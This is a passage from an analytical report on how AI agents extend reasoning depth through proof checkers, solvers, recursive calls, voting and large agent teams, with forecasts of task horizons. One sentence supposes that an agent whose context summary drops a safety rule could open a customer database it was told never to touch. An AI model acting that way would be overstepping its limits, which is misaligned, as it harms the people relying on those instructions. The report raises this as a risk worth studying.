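The first two affect the largest ratios most. A frontier projection may describe a stronger model than OpenAI and Google staff were using, so the ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer than 133 and 177. The 26.7-hour projection also looks high by METR's standards. If GPT-6 Astra's 50 percent horizon is about 40 hours (the work week that Faisal cites) and its curve is as flat as GPT-5's, its 80 percent horizon is only about 7 hours, which is still more than 30 times OpenAI's internal figure.

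Impossible requests could explain some of the rest. People have completed most of METR's tasks, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix an experiment that cannot work. Suppose one request in ten is impossible. To succeed on 80 percent of all requests, the agent must complete 89 percent of the possible ones. On a METR-style curve with an exponent of 1, this cuts the 80 percent horizon in half but the 50 percent horizon by only a fifth. If one request in five is impossible, the agent cannot reach 80 percent success on tasks of any length. Naam's comparison is therefore especially sensitive to impossible requests because it uses the 80 percent threshold.

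The choice of human comparison may matter even more. METR times people who are new to a project, whereas OpenAI's estimates may be closer to what its own researchers would need. On a handful of problems in one codebase, METR's staff were 5 to 18 times faster than people new to the code. If familiarity saves OpenAI's researchers as much time, Astra's 7 hours become 24 to 88 minutes. That is still 1.5 to about 7 times OpenAI's 12 to 16 minutes, a difference that messier tasks and impossible requests could plausibly explain. This reconciliation is rough because it relies on so few problems from a single codebase.

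The companies also count different things as success. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and tasks that take people longer count for more in the percentage. If an agent finishes most of a job and needs one correction, Anthropic could count it as leading the job, but OpenAI would not count it as finishing the job unaided.

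Changes in the mix of tasks make the trend inside a company hard to interpret. OpenAI acknowledges that its researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate, which would raise success rates even if the models had not improved. As agents improve, researchers may also give them vaguer and harder requests of the same estimated length, which would make the success rate understate progress. Running old and new models on the same sample of past requests would separate model improvement from changes in the tasks, provided that people reviewed the results by the same standard each time.

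## Allowing for code, solvers and proof checkers

Most depth tests make a model do all the reasoning itself, but an agent at work can write a program, run it and read the result. If it can hand long chains of inference to a program, a practice called offloading, its own reliable depth may not limit the work it can finish, which would make the forecast's fifth premise false.

ProLong shows how large the difference can be. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, was making frequent mistakes by depth 20. The SWI-Prolog interpreter proves a depth-22 statement in a median of 0.42 seconds, and its record of the proof is about 16,800 steps long.

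ProLong's questions are already in Prolog, so an agent that had one saved in a file could answer it with a single command. If the question were only in the prompt, the agent would have to copy it out without a mistake. That would take about 62,000 tokens, nearly the full output limit of most of the tested models. If the question were in English, the agent would also have to translate it into Prolog.

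### Translate, solve, read back

*Logic-LM* (2023) set out the basic method in three stages. A language model translates the problem into a formal language, a solver works out the answer, and a model or a simple program puts that answer into English. In the staff-access example, the model would write the four rules and the facts about Alice in Prolog, and the interpreter would do the four-step deduction. The solver follows fixed rules, so its reasoning is sound as long as the translation is correct.

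*LINC* (2023) pairs a language model with a theorem prover for first-order logic, a formal language that can express claims about "all" or "some" objects. The pairing improved results in nearly every setting tested and worked on problems with many more premises than the examples in the prompt. Its mistakes differed in kind and frequency from those of written reasoning, so each method could be used to catch some of the other's errors.

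Translation needs little inference depth, because a model can translate rule 4 without having translated rule 3. But the number of statements grows quickly. The table uses ProLong's typical problem sizes and assumes that each problem had to be translated from English. The last column shows the highest error rate per statement that would leave a 90 percent chance of a perfect translation, if errors are independent.

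| Depth | Rules and facts | Interpreter's steps | Interpreter's time | Tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35 | 63 | 0.03 s | 1 in 330 |
| 10 | 363 | 686 | 0.05 s | 1 in 3,400 |
| 16 | 2,454 | 4,670 | 0.13 s | 1 in 23,000 |
| 22 | 8,806 | 16,812 | 0.42 s | 1 in 84,000 |

Offloading replaces a long chain of inferences with a long list of separate translations. One bad translation can ruin the proof, since the proof uses every rule and fact. Offloading still usually helps, because an agent can recheck the translations one by one or write a short program to convert text with regular wording.

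### Accuracy with and without tools

*PrologMCP* (2026) compared models in their standard mode, models with extended reasoning, and models that passed the deduction to Prolog. Delegating to Prolog was more reliable than the standard mode, and its token use grew more slowly with depth than that of extended reasoning. But the problems were too shallow to show how much deeper models can reason by delegating. When the rules contained no negation, only GPT-4.1 in standard mode made mistakes, so delegation could not improve the reasoning models' accuracy on those problems.

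Puzzles are a harder test. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 disks and over a million for 20. A program of a few lines can produce the solution for any number of disks.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that reasoning models collapse on larger versions of such puzzles. *Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (2025) reran the tests with a Python interpreter and a scratchpad, because the models might have run out of room to write their answers. With these tools, reasoning models outperformed non-reasoning ones at various levels of difficulty.

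*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 with a different tool, a simulated Tower of Hanoi that tracked the disks, blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after each move. The models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. The two tools probably had different effects because a Python program can choose all the moves, while the simulation leaves every choice to the model.

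*Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for the board game Clue, in which players deduce which cards are hidden. A table of the remaining possibilities improved play, but GPT-4o-mini still made wrong deductions at about the same rate as without it.

Training can make simple tools more useful. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained models to solve problems about networks using a search command that finds every occurrence of a pattern in the text. The models then solved problems on networks of 1,000 nodes, much larger than those in training. Tests of off-the-shelf models, such as the Tower of Hanoi test, may therefore understate what an agent could do if trained to use its tools.

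### How a checker supports long arguments

A solver searches for an answer, while a proof checker only verifies an argument it is given. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, by the software verification company Galois, describes a trade-off between how much these tools can express and how easy they are to use. Some automatic solvers accept only a simple logical language, but they are predictable enough for Amazon to run them a billion times a day in its cloud-storage security. Proof assistants such as Lean can express advanced mathematics but are much harder to use.

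With a checker, unreliable steps add work to a long argument but don't make it impossible, provided that every part is within the model's ability. Suppose an argument has 29,511 parts and a model gets each part right 99.9 percent of the time. Without a checker, the chance that the whole argument is right is less than one in a trillion. With a checker, the model can see which parts failed and retry them. Even if only one attempt in ten succeeded, about 295,000 attempts would be enough on average to complete the argument with no logical gaps.

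The first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contains 29,511 theorems. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how a team of Claude agents wrote the proof in 11 days in August 2026. The agents followed a published version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof, so they had to translate and check a known argument and fill in the steps that human authors leave out. Anthropic reports that the work took about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each theorem in the final proof.

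The agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform that members of DAPLab, a Columbia University lab, helped to build. DAPLab (2026) describes it as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent proves one statement while taking the statements directly below it as given, and Lean checks that link, so no agent has to follow the whole argument.

This arrangement can waste work if a statement in the tree is false, because nobody can prove it. Other agents therefore usually reviewed each statement before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma after arguing through a case that it should have computed. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample before anyone had built on the lemma.

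After the last step was proved, the team recompiled every proof and then built everything together as one project. That build would have failed if the final theorem had relied on any unproved statement beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

### An argument 458 levels deep

Anthropic does not report the depth of its tree, but *FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang et al., 2026) measures a similar structure. The project used AI agents to formalize part of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. Its last major result depends on 30,298 definitions and theorems. Of these, 29 percent depend on nothing else in the project, and the median depth is two, but the result itself is 458 levels deep.

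A level differs from an inference step, since the proof of one theorem can contain many steps and a definition may contain none. Still, models that become unreliable at a depth of 10 or 20 on ProLong can evidently contribute to an argument hundreds of levels deep if a checker verifies each level before the next one builds on it.

In October 2026, the company Axiom Math finished formalizing the entire classification of finite simple groups. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof fills about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports 2.05 million declarations.

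The work also revealed 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The largest concerned a key step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. Axiom's team therefore had to find another route.

In both projects, human mathematicians had already worked out the main argument. The projects are strong evidence that agents can carry out a very long plan with a checker, but weaker evidence that they can devise one. However, Anthropic reports that Claude has formalized many of its new results while still looking for the proofs, apparently using partial Lean proofs to test ideas.

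### When a problem has no formal statement

Tools can remove the depth limit completely only if the agent can state the problem formally, translates it faithfully, has a solver that finishes in time, and calls the solver when it should. Each condition holds for only some work.

The staff-access rules are easy to state formally because they require no judgment. If the policy allowed access "where there is a reasonable business need", a person or model would have to decide what counts as reasonable before Prolog could apply the rule. METR's task of designing a useful AI evaluation is harder still, since nobody has a formal definition of a useful evaluation.

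Even in mathematics, writing a formal statement can take a lot of work. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians who use Lean, gives the example of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. One attempt just to state the conjecture in Lean needed more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Lean's main mathematics library.

Much ordinary work is partly formal. A programmer can check automatically that new code passes its tests, but not that its design will suit next year's needs. An agent can leave questions like the first to a tool, but must reason about questions like the second.

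### How often translations are wrong

Nie and colleagues tested translation into Lean on ten definitions and theorems from the group-theory literature. Six of the ten translations were correct without review, nine with feedback from a reviewer, and all ten with an improved set of review instructions. Because the sample is tiny, the true rate without review could be anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent. But if it is 60 percent, ten unreviewed translations in a row would all be correct less than 1 percent of the time.

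Errors were also common in the main project. Reviewers sent back 11 of 14 sections from one source text after the first round, although Lean had accepted the code. Lean can confirm that a statement is well formed and that a proof establishes it, but not that the statement means the same as the original. A translation might leave out an assumption, confuse "for every" with "for some", or define a slightly different object.

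Some sources were also missing assumptions, and different authors sometimes used the same name for different things, so even a literal translation of such a source would be wrong.

Agents can discover some translation errors while working on the proofs. If a mistake makes a statement false, nobody can prove it, and the agents eventually look for the reason. If it makes a statement too weak, a later proof that needs the full result may fail. The dangerous errors are those that leave the final statement provable, because no later proof depends on that statement.

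### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The final statement therefore needs the most careful checking. Xena shows how easily a statement can be wrong. Its example is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it allows zero as well as positive numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any attempted proof.

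Lean will accept a valid proof of a statement weaker than the one intended. OpenAI released 290 mathematical results with Lean code in October 2026, and by Xena's count the code for about 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of the papers presents a proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. A reader who saw the Lean code listed with the paper could easily assume that Lean had checked the main result.

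The amount of text that people must check varies widely. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a person wrote the statement to be proved in one line, and a separate program confirmed that the proof establishes exactly that statement, so mistakes in the intermediate definitions cannot weaken the result. The statement of the finite-groups theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional groups. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of those groups carefully.

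Xena considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right. If Axiom had defined one of the exceptional groups incorrectly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the claim that the list is complete would be false and could not be proved. This reasoning is weaker for a definition that is too broad, because a list with extra entries can still be complete.

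Checkers can also have faults. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the computer-security company Trail of Bits, describes a bug that made Lean show a bogus short proof as checked. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1. Anthropic guarded against such faults by also running its proof through nanoda, a separately written version of Lean's core checking program, and nanoda accepted every part.

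### Whether the solver finishes

ProLong is unusually easy for an interpreter because its problems never require backtracking. Other problems require searching through many combinations, and the search time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. No program can settle every question in first-order logic in finite time.

Whether a solver helps can depend on how the model states the problem. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) found that solvers improved results on constraint problems that require repeated backtracking, such as puzzles in which a wrong guess shows up only many steps later. A concise formulation was crucial, and prompting models to write one increased the share of correct code.

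Checking a finished proof is more predictable than searching for one, but it can still take a lot of computation. Building the Fermat proof takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 processor cores. Xena describes running out of memory while trying this on a personal machine, and refusing to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent a larger one.

### Knowing when to call a tool

A model also has to recognize when it needs a tool. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) compared two models that could run code while solving competition math problems. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used code on 99.7 percent of problems and MiniMax-M2.7 on 66.4 percent, but their scores were within about a point of each other on all three tests. Working without code on a third of the problems apparently lowered MiniMax's scores very little. However, both models scored over 90 percent on two of the tests, so this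 is weak evidence about problems that need more reasoning depth than a model has without tools.

ProLong found that the strongest models often stopped early with a wrong answer, which is a reason for concern about those problems. If a model does not detect that its reasoning has gone wrong, nothing prompts it to call a solver. An instruction to run every formal problem through the interpreter would avoid this, but the model would still have to identify which problems are formal.

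Tools can also hide poor reasoning. Megagon, a research lab, describes a study in which tools raised the accuracy of final answers by up to 19.3 points. When judges compared the reasoning, though, models without tools won up to 41.5 percent more often, because models with tools tended to use the output as a shortcut. The shortcut is harmless for a calculation, but if the agent has to build on an answer it cannot justify, a mistake in translating the problem for the tool is likely to go unnoticed.

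### Where a model's own depth still matters

Raw depth matters least where the agent can write down exactly what counts as a correct answer and a program can check whether an answer qualifies. This is possible in much of mathematics, many programming tasks and the mechanical application of clear rules. In these areas, a forecast based on depth without tools will probably underestimate what agents can do.

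Reasoning depth matters more when each step of a long argument requires judgment, as in working out how a court would apply several vague precedents or why a company's sales fell. An agent can offload the arithmetic, but it cannot use a solver to check whether an interpretation is sensible before basing further inferences on it. Depth also matters in choosing which statements to prove and checking whether they express what was intended. In the Fermat project, Claude often did this in long passages of ordinary written reasoning, where only other agents could catch its mistakes.

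This creates a mismatch in the data behind the forecast. METR's agents can run code, so their time horizons already include the benefit of offloading, while most depth tests exclude it. Some of the growth in time horizons may therefore come from better use of tools instead of deeper reasoning. To measure this, researchers could rewrite ProLong's programs as company policies in plain English, as Al-Negheimish and colleagues did for the staff-access example, and then test each generation of models with and without an interpreter.

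METR's tasks also come mainly from software and related fields, where offloading is easiest. A relation between depth and task length fitted to those tasks could greatly overstate how long agents can work on problems they cannot hand to a program.

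## Allowing for external memory and divided tasks

An agent can't hand work that needs judgment at every step to a solver, but it can divide that work among many model calls. Researchers call this decomposition. If each call makes a few inferences and passes on its result, the system can follow a much longer chain than any one call could. A forecast based on the reliable depth of a single call would then be too low.

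### Notes, summaries and calls within calls

The simplest way to carry work from one call to the next is to save notes, such as Alice's verified status. Notes for a puzzle may only have to record the current position, but notes for a month of programming would also have to record which approaches failed and what the client asked for.

Many agents take notes by replacing the older part of a run's record with a summary when the record gets too long for the model. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, warns that a summary written to help with the task may leave out safety rules that have not come up yet. An agent told at the start never to touch the customer database could lose that instruction before it has a reason to open the database.

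A model can make a recursive call to solve a subproblem. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes how this child call works in its own local context and returns only the answer to the parent call. This keeps the parent's text short however long the child works, but an answer such as "yes, Alice has verified status" doesn't show whether the child's deduction was sound.

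Models can sometimes complete a long task without dividing it. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model computed an MD5 hash, a fingerprint of a piece of data, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. Repeated sampling made the arithmetic in each basic operation reliable.

### Recursive language models

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) tests a system in which the main model never has to read the whole prompt. A program stores the prompt as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only basic facts about it, such as its length and opening words. The model then writes code to inspect parts of the prompt, call a model on selected pieces and save the answers. A short loop can launch thousands of these calls.

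In the main tests, GPT-5 directed the work and the cheaper GPT-5-mini answered the calls. The table gives scores in percent.

| Test | Input, in tokens | GPT-5 alone | With summaries | Stored prompt, no calls | Stored prompt and calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about code | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24 | 58 | 58 | 62 |
| Research across 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0 | 70.5 | 88 | 91 |
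| Labeling and counting entries | 131,000 | 44 | 46 | 36 | 56 |
| Finding pairs of entries | 32,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 44 | 58 |

GPT-5 can take in 272,000 tokens, so the 1,000 documents did not fit. Storing them outside the model accounts for nearly all of the gain on that test. The calls helped more on the last two tests, where the answer depends on almost every entry or pair. Letting calls make further calls, up to three levels deep, raised the score on pairs to 76 percent, though that test has only 20 questions. One level of calls cost an average of 33 cents per question, versus 16 cents for GPT-5 alone.

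Extra levels of calls can also lower scores. When Qwen3-Coder directed the work, its score on the code questions fell from 66 percent with no calls to 44 percent with three levels. It often made syntax errors, which spread to lower-level calls.

These four tests require a lot of work but probably little inference depth, because the system can handle most pieces separately. Zhang and colleagues also used LongCoT-mini, a version of the LongCoT benchmark in which subproblems depend on one another. This time GPT-5.2 directed the work, with and without hints on how to split the problems.

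| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | Recursive | Recursive, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 54% | 87% | 99% |
| Chess | 37% | 93% | 99% |
| Chemistry | 37% | 50% | 52% |
| Computer science | 40% | 11% | 46% |
| Math | 26% | 6% | 32% |

Without hints, the recursive system did far worse than GPT-5.2 alone in computer science and math, so a model that can solve pieces of a problem may still divide it badly. The large gains in logic and chess may come partly from running code, which only the recursive system could do.

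### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) divided a task as finely as possible. The task was the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves, and each move got its own call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning.

Each call to the model included the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left that disk in place. The model replied with a move and the resulting position, which a program passed to the next call.

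The system took at least three answers for each move and accepted one when it had three more votes than any other. It discarded answers longer than 750 tokens and answers in the wrong format, including positions with a missing or duplicated disk. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about one time in ten, compared with roughly one in a thousand for shorter ones. Discarding these answers also made several wrong votes on the same move less likely.

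The system made every move correctly. Move 10,241 needed 18 votes, far more than any other. In the wrong answers the team published for that move, the model mistook the bottom disk on one peg for the top one.

Three votes per move come to more than 3.1 million calls. The shortest answer in the first round of voting had 256 tokens, so the run probably produced at least 800 million tokens. Meyerson and colleagues estimated costs on a sample of moves before choosing a model. They report that GPT-4.1 mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models. The more expensive reasoning models would have cost more even with no mistakes and only one vote per move.

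### The voting arithmetic

Suppose that each vote is right with probability *p*, that the votes are independent, and that only one wrong answer competes with the right one. The system accepts whichever answer first leads by *k* votes. For every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer ahead, there is a mirror image that ends with the wrong answer ahead. The first has *k* more right votes than wrong ones and the second has *k* more wrong votes than right ones, so the first is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely. This gives

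P(right decision) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

The chance of getting all *s* moves right is this probability raised to the power *s*.

At 99 percent accuracy per vote, a lead of 3 produces a wrong decision about once in 970,000 moves. The chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves is therefore about 34 percent. A lead of 4 produces one about once in 96 million moves, which raises the chance to about 99 percent. The table shows the smallest lead that gives at least a 90 percent chance of a perfect run.

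| Accuracy per vote | Lead needed | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 40 | 200 |

A model with 99 percent accuracy per move has an even chance of completing 69 moves without voting, and about 67 million moves when the winning answer must lead by 4 votes. The model itself is no better at any single move, and each move costs only about four times as much. This is a serious problem for the forecast's fifth premise, that dividing work does not break the link between depth and task length.

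Voting works best on small pieces of work, because answers agree only if they match exactly. By the team's formula, at 99 percent accuracy, giving each call 100 moves instead of one would roughly double the total cost. Giving it 1,000 moves would multiply the cost by about 17,000, because two answers that long would rarely match.

### When votes share the same mistake

Suppose one of the million moves is unusually hard, and the model gives the same wrong answer to it 60 percent of the time. The model's average accuracy barely changes. But if an answer needs a lead of 4 votes to win, the right answer wins that move only 16 percent of the time, so the chance of a perfect run falls from 99 to 16 percent. Raising the required lead to 10 lowers that chance to below 2 percent, because more votes make the system more likely to settle on the model's most frequent answer, which here is wrong.

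In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found moves like this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which red and blue pieces swap sides on a single row. They also supplied the strategy and used a separate model call for each move. The table shows how often GPT-5.2, at low reasoning effort, solved the whole puzzle.

| Pieces per color | Moves | One answer per move | With voting | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
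| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, success rises and falls as the puzzle grows, so no single length marks the system's limit. Success depends on whether the puzzle contains a move that GPT-5.2 usually gets wrong. Its most common mistake on the hardest moves was to add an extra piece to a long run of identical ones. One such mistake ruins the solution, because every later call starts from the wrong position with no record of how it arose.

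With lookahead, the model predicts eight moves at a time. When answers for the next move disagree, the system also counts the model's predictions for that move from the previous position. On the hardest move of the 15-piece puzzle, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started there, but every time when it started two moves earlier. Dividing a task into the smallest possible steps can therefore remove context that would have helped the model, and reasoning several steps ahead within one call is still useful. Solving this puzzle with lookahead took an average of 7.8 million tokens, compared with 1.4 million for ordinary voting.

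Since adding a piece makes the board too long, a simpler fix might be for a program to count the cells and reject the answer, much as Meyerson and colleagues rejected positions with missing disks. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that discarding suspect answers would catch every error a model makes confidently. They also found that different models struggle with different moves, so taking votes from several models might help.

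### What makes a task divisible

The Tower of Hanoi is easy to divide because people already know the strategy, a short list describes the whole position, and each step has one correct move. Most long tasks lack at least one of these features.

In a small follow-up, Meyerson and colleagues had agents propose ways to split multiplication problems and vote on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95 percent of those with two six-digit numbers. This is encouraging, but good ways to split multiplication are already well known. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), the mistakes that start a failure in agent runs of 20 to 200 steps are mostly errors of reasoning and planning. Voting on plans is also harder than voting on moves, since two good plans may have little in common.

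Some states also cannot be divided into local pieces. In the alliances task, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually failed by five steps, each call would need the whole network because one update can affect any relationship in it.

*Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) analyzes mathematically what a team gains by splitting up an input. If 32 agents track 1,024 changes to an object, each can combine its own 32 changes, and the team can then merge the results in pairs over five more rounds. That takes about 37 rounds instead of 1,024. But to identify the friend of Bob's boss, the team must find the boss before it can look up the friend. A chain of *k* such look-ups takes on the order of *k* rounds, however many agents share the work. Dividing the task lets each agent handle a single look-up, but it doesn't reduce the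 task's inference depth, and one wrong message can still make the answer wrong.

Experiments with working agents show a similar contrast. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams with single agents in 260 setups with equal computing budgets. The teams' best result was an 81 percent relative improvement over a single agent on financial analysis, which is easy to divide. On a planning game with sequential constraints, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 percent. Teams that combined separate work without checking it multiplied errors about 17-fold, compared with about fourfold for teams with a central coordinator. Part of the loss comes from dividing a fixed budget, so a team with far more computing power than a single agent might do better.

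### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

In September 2026, OpenAI used such a team to solve the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds even when the fluid's initial motion and the force on it are smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens.

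If 10,000 agents shared this equally, each wrote 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. This rough average suggests that the agents reasoned separately for long stretches between messages, unlike in the Hanoi experiment, where each call was tiny.

The most obvious benefit of a large team is speed, since 10,000 agents working for 88 hours do about as much work as one agent would in a century. A team can also try many approaches. If each agent had an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of finding the proof, at least one of 10,000 agents would find it more than 99 percent of the time, and a proof checker could confirm which attempt had worked. The real benefit is probably smaller, because agents running on the same model are likely to miss the same things.

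Speed and variety are expensive. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports an OpenAI researcher's estimate that the computing cost several million dollars. The blogger Simon Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. Navier–Stokes accounts for about $6.5 million of that.

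The agents also had help from people. OpenAI staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. After about 100 agents solved a related problem, on the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity, staff moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. Staff also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group, then shared them with the others. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof relied heavily on a strategy by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had combined an infinite sequence of solutions to produce infinite speeds. Their method required a force that was not smooth enough for the prize problem.

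The success is therefore weak evidence of how deeply one model can reason. The proof could have come from a few agents that each worked out a long argument, or from thousands that each added a short piece. OpenAI reports no attempt by a single agent with the same token budget, and the internal model was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, so better individual reasoning may explain part of the result. The Euler problem took only about 100 agents and 50 hours, which suggests the larger team may have mattered more for speed than for reaching a depth that a smaller team could not.

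## Checking the forecast against earlier predicted limits

The forecast assumes that reliable depth will keep growing. Since 2022, several prominent researchers have argued that language models had reached, or would soon reach, a limit on multi-step reasoning, and enough time has passed to check their predictions. The mathematical results about what a model can compute in one pass still hold. Models have since exceeded most of the limits that researchers found by testing them, some within a year, though parts of those limits remain.

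### Do errors compound?

The AI researcher Yann LeCun made the best-known argument for a limit in March 2023, at a public debate, NYU's *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* Suppose that each token a model writes has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)^*n*

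which shrinks exponentially as answers get longer. Notes titled *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("autoregressive LLMs always err") preserve LeCun's tweets on the subject, which concede that training can make *e* smaller but hold that it cannot eliminate the problem. A year later, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, called the problem unfixable "without a major redesign". According to PPC Land, LeCun was still making the argument in September 2025.

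This is the step-accuracy formula applied to tokens. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects them.

The assumption about recovery matters most. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of the argument that allows for recovery. At each step, let *ε* be the chance of a new mistake, and *c* the chance that a model that has gone wrong gets back to the right result. The success rate levels off at *c*/(*c* + *ε*) instead of falling to zero. With *ε* at 1 percent and no recovery, a model completes 500 steps correctly 0.7 percent of the time. If *c* is 10 percent, its success rate levels off at 91 percent. Dziri and colleagues expected *c* to be far smaller than *ε* because they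 assumed that a model would recover only by luck, but models that reason at length also check their work on purpose.

Models now complete tasks so long that their errors are unlikely to be both frequent and permanent. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, report that GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps without using tools. Even if each step took only one token, a 1 percent error rate per token would give a plan of that length about one chance in 35 million of being valid if no errors were repaired. GPT-5 must have made errors far less often, repaired them, or both.

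LeCun's exception for a "major redesign" makes the prediction harder to score. GPT-6 Astra's recurrent layers might count as one, but the largest gains came earlier. DeepSeek-R1 generates one token at a time, as DeepSeek-V3 does, and differs from it mainly in training. The formula holds under its assumptions, but it poorly predicted how long a correct answer could get.

### What one pass can compute

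The theorems about single-pass answers are better supported. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proved that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Roughly, these are problems that enough processors working in parallel can solve in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input. If some widely believed conjectures are true, such a transformer cannot solve two simple-looking problems. One is imitating any given finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one at a time and updates its state by fixed rules. The other is deciding whether a chain of one-way links leads from one point in a network to another.

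Written reasoning raises the limit by an amount that depends on how much the model writes. The table gives the results that *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves or cites for an input of length *n*.

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Perhaps slightly more, but still not whether one-way links connect two points |
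| About *n* | Any finite-state machine |
| About *n*² | Whether one-way links connect two points |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The gains come mainly from a transformer's ability to use each written token as memory. With *t* written steps, it can carry out *t* steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It cannot carry out much more than about *t*² + *n*² steps, where *n* is the length of the input, so a short chain of thought cannot replace a long computation.

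These results still stood in August 2026, when *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) summarized the field. But they are little help in predicting a particular depth, because they cover how a fixed model behaves as inputs grow without limit. A single-pass depth of five or 500 on the inputs people use would be consistent with them. The positive results also assume an idealized form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer looks up earlier tokens, and they prove that suitable weights exist without showing that training will find them.

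*The Parallelism Tradeoff* concluded more broadly that any model trained at massive scale would probably have similar limits, because training at that scale depends on parallel computation. Astra's looped layers may be an exception. If they let the chain of hidden steps grow with the text, Astra falls outside the theorem's assumptions, and the theorem, though still true, would no longer describe the leading models.

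### Multiplication and logic puzzles

Dziri and colleagues also tested models on multiplication, logic grids and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. In 2023, GPT-4 got 59 percent of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger problems. The team then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. The trained model was almost perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed every intermediate step.

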